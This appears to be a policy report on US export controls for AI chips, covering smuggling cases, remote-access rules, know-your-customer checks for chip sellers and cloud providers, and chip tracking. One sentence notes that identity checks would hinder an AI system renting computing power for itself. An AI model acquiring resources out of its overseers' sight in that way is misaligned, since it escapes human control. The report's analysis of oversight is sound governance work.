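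In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it took another eighteen months to formally withdraw it. Meanwhile, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy the chips without a licence, and data centres there multiplied.

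President Trump loosened the policy on China itself in December 2025, when he cleared sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, in return for a 25 percent fee to the American government. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, citing figures released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reports that officials approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The companies had sought 3.4 million. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as allegedly military-backed.

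Few of these chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, Outlook India reports. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

The current rules date from 19 November 2026, when an interim BIS rule on remote access took effect and removed most of the Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. They now also need one to supply anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient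 is American or has an American parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for dealings that involve only preapproved companies.

The rule also restricts sales to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from the embargoed countries, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign foundries. The rule may still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, and at their direction, so BIS itself may not have wanted it.

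### Who sees the end user

A GPU passes through several companies before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs it, and a contract manufacturer, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes it. A server maker such as Super Micro builds it into a server, which often holds eight GPUs. The server then goes to a data centre, directly or through a distributor. The data centre's owner may use the server or rent it to tenants, who may have customers of their own.

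| Company | Whom it deals with | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Server makers and large buyers | Where a server goes after the first sale |
| Server maker | Distributors and data centres | Whether the named buyer keeps the server |
| Distributor | The next buyer | Later resales, and who rents the server |
| Data centre | Its tenants | Who owns a tenant, or for whom the tenant works |
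| Tenant | Its own customers | What those customers do with the results |

The companies closest to the end user know the most about that user, but they are often small foreign firms with little to lose from a sale that breaks American law. Nvidia has the most influence over the other companies in the supply chain because it can refuse to supply them, but it knows the least about the end user. A dishonest distributor can also pass false information up the chain, which leads the server maker to file a plausible end-use statement that Nvidia has no obvious reason to doubt.

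Unlike many of the workshops that supplied parts to Khan's network, everyone who handles a GPU server in this chain knows what it is for. Almost all the uncertainty is about who will use it.

### Four criminal cases

Only one of the main cases has produced publicly confirmed convictions. In the Operation Gatekeeper investigation, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The federal prosecutor called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets, according to the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025). The scheme received more than $50 million in wire transfers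 from companies and people with ties to China.

The American government cleared the H200 for sale to China within weeks of Hsu's plea, which weakens the claim that every H200 in China is an unacceptable danger. The decision does not make his earlier exports lawful, because sellers still need a licence for each sale.

Operation Gatekeeper prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia technology company, with conspiring to violate the export rules, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York company, with conspiring to smuggle goods, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). Hsu's plea does not prove the charges against them.

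In the largest case, an indictment unsealed on 19 March 2026 charges Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two associates with conspiring to divert servers to China. Prosecutors allege about $2.5 billion in sales since 2024 to an intermediary in Southeast Asia, identified in court papers only as "Company-1", according to Chen in DIGITIMES Asia. The men allegedly had this company place the orders to hide that the servers would end up in China, the broadcaster KEYT reports. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro says it has a robust compliance programme and is cooperating with the investigation. Prosecutors have yet to prove their account (Nonpro Archive, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026).

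If the allegations are true, one of the server maker's own senior executives helped deceive the company's compliance staff and the government, and better paperwork from the buyer would not have exposed him. This differs from the usual picture, in which a distributor deceives the manufacturer.

Greg Lui's case fits that description more closely. Lui, who owns the Californian firm Earthmade Computer, and unnamed partners allegedly smuggled servers worth more than $300 million to China. NDTV Profit reports that the servers went first to Malaysia and Singapore, to which exports did not then require an American licence, and that they allegedly gave American manufacturers false documents about the destination. Prosecutors have charged Lui with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. A court has yet to decide whether he is guilty.

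Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the H200. The defendants include Super Micro employees and an Nvidia manager, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the network smuggled 74 servers to China and tried to send another 56, which Taiwan's coast guard seized in May. They call the Nvidia manager the network's "core figure". NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case* describes this as the first known prosecution of an Nvidia employee over chip diversion.

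The manager is charged with forgery and breach of trust, not illegal export. Because Taiwan has not yet aligned its controls with the American ones, though it plans to, its prosecutors have had to rely on other local laws. The South African authorities also had to choose between laws when they prosecuted members of Khan's network. A transit state can punish smugglers without copying every American control, but only if they have broken some other law.

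### How many chips?

Smugglers don't declare restricted chips as such, so any total has to be inferred. One method is to add up the criminal cases. Most of them include a dollar value, which can be converted into a number of chips using an order in Lui's charging papers. In that order, 27 servers with H100 chips cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 per server. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about $35,000 per GPU.

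| Case | What the figure counts | Implied number of GPUs | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | $160 million of chips, exported or attempted | About 4,500 | Guilty pleas |
| Super Micro, low figure | "Hundreds of servers" diverted | 1,600–8,000 | Alleged |
| Super Micro, high figure | $2.5 billion of sales to Company-1 | About 71,000 | Alleged |
| Lui | $300 million of servers | About 8,500 | Alleged |
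| Taiwan | 74 servers that reached China | About 600 | Alleged |

The total is between about 15,000 and 85,000 GPUs, and the Super Micro case accounts for nearly all of that range. The low estimate for that case comes from an official quoted by the Department of Justice, who accused the defendants of diverting hundreds of servers but may not have meant the number precisely. The high estimate assumes that everything Company-1 bought went to China and that its servers cost no more than Lui's, although newer models probably cost more. Even the low total depends mostly on allegations, and the Gatekeeper figure includes chips that never left the United States.

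Official enforcement figures do not narrow the range much. The Commerce and Justice departments say that 17 defendants in six investigations face charges over "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. At Lui's price, each billion dollars would buy about 28,000 GPUs. But the official total is not an independent estimate, because most of it presumably comes from the same Super Micro indictment.

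The cases also leave out whatever investigators missed. If D is the number of chips in known cases and q is the share of all smuggled chips that investigators discover, the true total is

N = D / q

The total would be 30,000 to 170,000 chips if q were one half, and 75,000 to 425,000 if q were one fifth. Nobody outside the smuggling networks knows q, so this kind of estimate depends heavily on a guess.

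Economists studying the trade with Russia avoided that problem by looking for abnormal increases in exports to transit countries. The same method would work badly for AI chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand did start importing far more of them than would be expected from their economies, but some of those chips stayed in local data centres. An unexplained rise in imports would therefore give at most an upper limit on smuggling.

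Even the highest total based on known cases is less than a tenth of the 879,000 chips that American officials approved for Chinese buyers in six months, so a change in licensing policy could in principle let Chinese buyers get far more chips than the known smugglers have supplied. But smugglers can also supply chips that officials would refuse to license. By the performance measure in the American rules, one B300 has about 3.4 times the performance of an H200.

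### Nvidia's reply

Dent's *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (2026) reports that American officials have pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. The charge became more serious with the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and had bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of "willful blindness" (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

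The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. In late November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the two departments announced no charges in their statement on the criminal investigation.

The timing partly favours Nvidia, which cut off Megaspeed within weeks of the request for records and more than a year before the government blacklisted Megaspeed. But the published dates do not show that Nvidia's own checks had found a problem before investigators asked.

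Nvidia's main defence concerns what it believed about its customers. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), its chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would do so. He added that no company could stop smuggling on its own. Nvidia has created a chief compliance officer post and a board committee on export controls, and has developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggled chips.

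Huang had told House investigators two days earlier that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". His statement for the Senate said only that he had not believed the company was doing so. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, notes that a later finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the Senate statement.

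For years Huang had said there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. At the Senate hearing he acknowledged that computers containing restricted Nvidia chips were being smuggled there, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. He also admitted that he had not told Nvidia's board about a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. A chief executive's undisclosed personal tie to a customer makes it hard for the company to vet that customer impartially.

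Statements about belief don't fully answer the charge, because "knowledge" under American export rules includes awareness of a high probability. A seller can't protect itself by declining to draw an obvious conclusion. The public record does not yet establish what Nvidia's staff saw and when. So far prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness in their smuggling investigations, not a target, according to people quoted in The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. In the Taiwanese case, Nvidia says its own investigation found no sign that its manager knew of any diversion.

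### Renting chips abroad

Export rules apply when somebody ships goods or transmits software or technology. When a Chinese company rents a GPU in Malaysia, the GPU stays there. The company sends data and instructions over the internet and receives the results, which may include a trained AI model. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules because the provider sends the user no controlled item. The earlier sale of the GPU to the Malaysian data centre was an export, but sales to Malaysian companies needed no licence at the time.

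Since October 2023, exporters had needed a licence for advanced chips destined "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not say whether a chip was "for" a company that only rented it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes a widespread assumption afterwards that Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy.

The November 2026 rule restricts rental by controlling the hardware. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides companies from embargoed countries with more than a set amount of computing power. BIS measures that power in total processing performance (TPP):

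TPP = 2 × peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations × bit length of the operation

The limit is the sum of this figure over all the chips to which those companies have access. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the limit of 12 million corresponds to

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

It takes 223 B300s to reach the limit. Companies can't avoid it by dividing the work between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that operate as a single system. The rule covers operators as well as exporters. If a Malaysian data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to Chinese customers, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

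BIS also maintains that some past rentals were already illegal. It reads the 2023 rule to mean that a chip was "for" a Chinese company if that company bought it, even indirectly, or used more than half of the data centre's computing power. Suppose a foreign data centre has 10,000 H100s. If one Chinese company rents 6,000 of them, BIS would say the sale of the chips had needed a licence since 2023. If it rents 4,000, only the new limit applies. If all Chinese tenants together rent 700, neither the 2023 rule nor the new limit applies.

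The claim about the 2023 rule is open to challenge. A chip bought with a Chinese company's money can reasonably be described as "for" that company. But a test of more than half the computing power is hard to find in the phrase "for an entity", and even harder to reconcile with BIS's own advice that computing services were outside its rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, so a company facing penalties could argue that BIS lacked that power.

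Much less is known about the scale of overseas rental than about its legal status. The four Southeast Asian countries were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott mentioned reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Neither the import rankings nor these reports show how many chips were rented. Data centres had little reason to publish lists of tenants, and import figures do not distinguish a chip that a Chinese company rents from one used by a local bank or one awaiting shipment to China.

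The new rule may produce the first real count of how much computing power companies from embargoed countries rent from foreign data centres. Data centres that already provide these companies with large amounts must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. BIS would learn who rents how much, but only from the operators that apply. The public might learn little, because the government does not normally publish licensing data. The House committee's chairman had to use a special legal power to release the H200 figures.

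For the United States, rental has one advantage over smuggling, because a compute provider can end a tenant's access but nobody can easily recall a server from a warehouse in China. However, the provider can't take back a model that the tenant has already trained and copied. The November rule may shift some of the rental business to American data centres instead of ending it, because chips there have never been exported and the rule's text does not stop a Chinese company from renting them.

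## What would know-your-customer checks require of AI chip and cloud suppliers?

Since 19 November 2026, companies that sell advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre have had to ask who rents computing power there. Banks have long had a similar duty, called know-your-customer (KYC). A supplier under such a duty must establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. Chip sellers can find out some of this, and compute providers, which rent out computing power from their data centres, can find out more.

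### The checks in order

| Check | What a chip seller can examine | What a compute provider can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The buyer's registration, address and accounts | The tenant's registration, payment details and login addresses |
| Ownership | The buyer's parent companies and shareholders | The tenant's parent companies and shareholders |
| Purpose | An end-use statement and the data centre's own customer checks | The tenant's stated purpose and the general type of work on the chips |
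| Plausibility | Whether the buyer has the money, space and electricity for the order | Whether the amount of computing suits the tenant's business |
| Monitoring | Very little after delivery | How many chips the tenant uses, and for how long |
| Records and reports | Sales, shipping papers and answers from the data centre | Bills and usage data |

Identity documents show that a company exists, but even a shell company can provide them. Hao Global, the Texas firm whose owner pleaded guilty to smuggling chips, had virtually no assets, so its financial accounts would have been more useful to a seller than its registration. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, mention a different use for identity checks. Requiring every account to belong to a real legal entity would make it harder for an AI system to rent computing power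 for itself.

BIS's November rule requires a data centre to check whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant, so the name of the tenant's parent company is not enough. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. The requirement is hard to meet when a tenant comes from a country whose company register does not list the real owners.

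A supplier can tell little about purpose from the hardware, because the same server can train a model for a bank or an army. Whom the tenant works for matters more. Holland & Knight points out that the rule also covers a tenant from a permitted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, so a chip seller would need to know about a company three steps down the supply chain.

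A compute provider is much better placed than a chip supplier to monitor its customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They think this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model) and to measure how much computing a customer has used. But without access to the customer's code and data, a provider can't tell what data a model was trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

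Suppliers also have to keep evidence of their checks. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects sellers to hold records of the data centre's customer checks. A seller that ships without a licence must warn the buyer that a later change of use could require one.

### Can the buyer use what it orders?

A seller can compare an order with the buyer's electricity supply. Take the $2.5 billion of servers that Company-1 allegedly bought in the Super Micro case. At the price in the Lui case, about $281,000 per server, the money would buy

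$2,500,000,000 / $281,000 ≈ 8,900 servers

Nvidia gives 10.2 kW as the maximum power of its own eight-GPU H100 server, so 10 kW is a fair round figure. The servers would need

8,900 × 10 kW = 89,000 kW, or about 90 MW

before cooling, which might bring the total above 100 MW. No figure for Company-1's data-centre space seems to be public, so an outsider can't finish the comparison. A seller could have finished it by asking for a lease or a power contract. A buyer with 10 MW, for example, could have run at most 1,000 of the servers.

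The estimate is rough but doesn't need to be precise. Even if the servers were newer models that each cost twice as much and used 50% more power, they would still need about 67 MW. A more serious complication is that Company-1 may have had an innocent reason to own no data centre, since distributors buy servers to resell them. In that case, the seller has to ask the same question about the distributor's customers, and if the distributor refuses to name them, the seller has a reason to stop the sale.

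The check is much less useful for small orders. At Lui's price, the $160 million of chips in the Operation Gatekeeper case would correspond to about 570 servers, which would need less than 6 MW. The 130 servers in the Taiwanese case would have needed 2 MW at most. Many ordinary data centres have that much power. In May 2025 BIS advised sellers to look closely at data centres above 10 MW, according to National Law Review, and both orders would have needed well under that. A check at the time of sale also can't reveal whether a buyer with a real data centre will later send the servers elsewhere.

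### A threshold for compute providers

In 2023, American cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed that year that the US government require know-your-customer checks on customers who use enough computing power to train the most capable models. Providers would gather information on these customers, look for fraud, keep records, and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the United States would try to persuade other countries to adopt it.

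Egan and Heim argued for checking rentals because a cloud provider can see how much computing power each tenant uses and limit it, which a chip exporter cannot do after a sale. A few exported chips are of little concern, but a buyer in China can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. Because providers keep this control, Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese rentals, which they thought would take business from American companies and encourage China to rely on its own chips. They suggested barring only companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, from renting above the threshold. The November rule also uses a threshold, but it applies to every company headquartered in an embargoed country, blacklisted or not.

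The proposed threshold is a total number of calculations, because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert the bill:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × useful operations per second per chip

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a figure of 10²⁶ operations for its reporting duties. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Then

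10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

which is 10,000 chips running for 289 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the customer would pay about $139 million. Few customers spend that much, which is the main attraction of a high threshold. Heim and colleagues likewise expect the burden to fall on customers whose work costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

Converting billed chip-hours into operations is less exact than counting the chip-hours. Software that uses the chips half as efficiently performs half as many operations in the same chip-hours, and the provider may not know how efficient a customer's software is. Training methods also improve, so a run of a given size produces a better model each year, and Egan and Heim therefore wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly.

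The November rule's limit, equal to about 758 H100s, applies to the computing power available at one time, not to the total used over time. A cluster just below the limit would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies to much smaller customers than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would.

### Work spread over several providers

Suppose a customer needs C operations in total, and each provider reports only customers who use more than T. If the customer divides the work equally among n providers, each provider sees C / n. None of them files a report when

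C / n < T

A customer can avoid a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations by splitting a job of 1.5 × 10²⁶ evenly between two providers. Each provider sees only 0.75 × 10²⁶, so both can apply the rule correctly and neither reports the job to the government. The same split works at a single provider if the customer has two accounts and the provider does not notice that they have the same owner.

Chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, so long distances between them slow the training down. This makes dividing the work among providers more expensive, but still possible. Egan and Heim therefore say the threshold needs cooperation among providers and with the government. They also want official guidance on how much information rival providers may share under antitrust law.

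The November rule deals with this problem only where the data centres are linked. It does not add up what one company rents from unconnected operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three such operators, 2,100 in all, without any operator exceeding the limit, unless that operator had other customers from embargoed countries.

### What providers could do besides checking names

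Heim and colleagues go further than Egan and Heim and describe four roles for compute providers. Providers would secure their data centres against the theft of AI models, keep records of use, verify what customers tell regulators, and restrict customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues compare providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding.

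Verification is the most ambitious of these roles. If a developer said that a training run had stayed below a reporting threshold, the provider could check the statement against its own usage data. Such data can't confirm more detailed claims, such as those about safety tests. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such claims without revealing their data, but say that this needs more research. They also acknowledge that providers can't yet reliably classify a customer's work if the customer tries to disguise it. It is therefore safer to base a rule on the amount of computing than on its type.

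Some of the largest AI developers own their data centres or have exclusive arrangements with a cloud company. They could claim that their use is internal and that there is no customer to check. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover internal use as well, while Egan and Heim mainly recommend studying the question further.

### American rules and bills

| Measure | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
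|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule, January 2024 | Cloud companies identify foreign customers | Apparently never made final |
| BIS guidance, May 2025 | Chip sellers look for warning signs | Advisory |
| BIS rule, January 2026 | Chinese buyers of licensed chips screen remote users | Final rule |
| BIS rule, November 2026 | Chip sellers obtain the data centre's customer checks | In force, open to comment until 19 January 2027 |
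| Chip Security Act | Exported chips have a tracking or inventory mechanism | Cleared for the annual defence bill, not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of newer chips to China for at least 18 months, and limits on remote access | Cleared for the annual defence bill, not yet law |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | BIS rewards people who report smuggling | Passed by the Senate, not yet law |

The January 2024 proposal came closest to what Egan and Heim wanted. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and the American companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend record-keeping to domestic customers who train models near the frontier. The proposal relied partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump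 revoked on 20 January 2025. A 2021 order still supported the identity checks, so the proposal probably lapsed more for political than for legal reasons.

BIS published its May 2025 guidance when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The main warning sign, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, is a data centre that will use the chips to train AI models for companies based in China or another embargoed country. BIS said that such work might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and that it could add foreign companies that did it to the Entity List. The guidance created no new licence requirement, but it could matter in court, because a seller who has ignored an official warning sign will find it harder to deny knowing about a diversion.

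BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allowed case-by-case sales of chips such as the H200 to China. It requires the final recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. A Chinese company would have to keep out users whom the American government has barred, and BIS would have few ways to confirm that it had done so. The condition has had little practical effect so far, because few of the approved chips seem to have arrived.

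The November rule is the strictest. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. When an American-owned recipient in Malaysia, Singapore or one of the other three listed countries receives chips without a licence, the supplier must report to BIS every month.

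The rule is less clear about what happens to a data centre that already serves Chinese customers and does not apply for a licence by February 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule says that such a data centre will "face future export restrictions", but WilmerHale observes that BIS doesn't say which prohibition a licence would exempt it from. The threat to future supplies may be enough to make an operator comply if it has to keep buying American chips, but an operator that already has all the chips it needs has less reason to do so.

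Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December 2026 the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act won the last approval they needed to be included in the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so both are likely to become law. The AI Overwatch Act's remote-access provisions might settle some of the doubt about whether BIS has power over rentals.

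### Cost, privacy and false papers

A high threshold for each customer would keep costs low, because a provider would investigate only its largest customers. The November rule is more expensive to follow than its threshold suggests because the limit applies to all embargoed companies at a data centre taken together. An operator with thousands of small tenants therefore has to know who owns most of them before it can say that it is below the limit. Large cloud companies already have compliance departments for such work, but a small operator in Malaysia may find it cheaper to turn away customers with complicated ownership, including lawful ones.

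Egan and Heim argue that a scheme based on usage data requires no privacy trade-off, because providers already have these data for billing. That is true of collecting the data but less so of sharing them. A competitor could infer from the number of chips an AI company rents, and for how long, when its next model is due and roughly how large it will be, so reports to the government would need protection against leaks. Under the November rule, information about a data centre's tenants also goes to the company that sold it the chips, which may do business with the tenants' competitors.

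Some data centre operators will be unable to share their tenant lists with the seller because a contract or local privacy law forbids it. The rule then treats them much like operators that are hiding something. BIS has a reason for this, since smugglers would otherwise claim confidentiality. An independent auditor could perhaps examine the list and give the seller only a result, but the seller would still have to convince BIS that the result was sufficient information.

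A tenant can rent computing power from a data centre and resell it, so the data centre knows the reseller but not the user. The January 2024 proposal would have made foreign resellers of American cloud services do the identity checks themselves. The November rule leaves the main responsibility with the chip seller and the data centre, which have to rely on what the reseller tells them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies that finance data centres to review relationships with resellers too.

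Buyers can use false papers to defeat any check that only collects their statements. An honest seller will accept a false ownership declaration if nothing contradicts it, and the declaration then becomes part of the record showing that the seller was careful. Evidence that doesn't come from the buyer, such as a power company's confirmation of an electricity contract or a visit to the site, is harder to fake. Even this evidence doesn't help if the seller's staff take part in the fraud, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

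An informant inside a company might expose violations. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, people whose original information led to a penalty could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. Credible reports would have to lead to an investigation within 60 days, and employers could not retaliate against whoever made them. Because alleged sales run into the billions, the reward could be large enough to persuade an employee to risk their career.

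### Location checks built into chips

A location check would let a chip designer learn something about a chip's whereabouts after the first sale. In the most direct version, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another device can't answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the distance to the chip is at most

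distance ≤ 200 km × (reply time in milliseconds / 2)

If a chip answers a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 km away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to reply. A fast reply can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but a slow one only raises a suspicion that it isn't, because a busy network can delay a message even from the next building. The method works only if nobody can copy the key.

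Such a check would be most useful against smuggling through transit countries, as alleged in the Lui case. If a batch of servers stopped responding soon after delivery, the seller could ask to inspect them and hold back the next order. The check would not help with rentals, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is still where it is supposed to be.

The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require this technology. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 0 in March 2026 did not oblige companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). It accepted existing security practices as a way to comply and let the commerce secretary waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness. Companies would also have to report credible information about diversion,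 according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists data centre inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chip as three ways to comply with the bill. The bill's effect will depend heavily on which of these the Commerce Department accepts. If it accepts a statement from the buyer, the bill will add little to the end-use statements that smugglers already falsify.

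The industry's main objection has been that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. His account became more believable on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track where processors are for government audits.

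Others think the bill is too weak. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects to the wording that allows "periodic" inspections. An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can bring missing servers back for the day or remove servers that should not be there. Rehman notes that nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. This is a good point, although the wording doesn't prevent the Commerce Department from ordering surprise visits.

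Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The March version gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism on exported chips. If the final bill keeps that deadline and becomes law this winter, companies could export chips without one until the winter of 2027–28. The requirement would apply to later exports, so chips already abroad would be covered only if someone exported them again, moved them within a country in a way that counts as a transfer, or chose to install software such as Nvidia's.

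## Have other industries agreed on customer checks and kept to them?

DNA manufacturers, banks and makers of nuclear equipment have all agreed on standards for deciding whom to serve. Companies wrote some of these standards and governments wrote others. The standards differ most in who checks that firms follow them.

| Standard | Who set it | Who checks compliance | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
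| Gene synthesis protocol, 2009 | Five DNA companies | Their consortium, when a company joins | Mainly reputation |
| American DNA policy, 2026 | The White House | A federal standards agency | Federal research money |
| Wolfsberg principles, 2000 | A group of large banks | Each bank | Mainly reputation, unless the bank also broke the law |
| Financial Action Task Force standards, 1990 | Governments | Experts from other countries | Public listing of the country |
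| Reactor vendors' principles, 2011 | Nine vendors and a think tank | The vendors | Mainly reputation |
| Leybold Charter, 1992 | The company's board | The company's export control office | The employee's job |

### Synthetic DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to match sequences that customers send them. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Two years later an association founded by five German companies drafted a code of conduct under which software would compare each order with a public gene database and human experts would examine the match. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that the experts' work was expensive, particularly because the price of synthetic DNA was falling.

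In 2009 five large producers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and adopted a common protocol. Members compare each order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. If a sequence raises concern, the company looks into the customer's institution and intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The consortium's founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, also commits members to keep records for eight years and to refuse and report suspicious orders.

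The consortium's five founders already produced 80 percent of all synthesised genes, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) reports that the consortium now has 36 members and about 80 percent of the market. If both figures are right, 31 more companies have joined without reducing the share of the market outside the consortium. A widely used estimate that 20 percent of orders go unscreened, repeated in *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), may be little more than that market share subtracted from 100. If so, it assumes that every member screens every order and that no outsider screens any.

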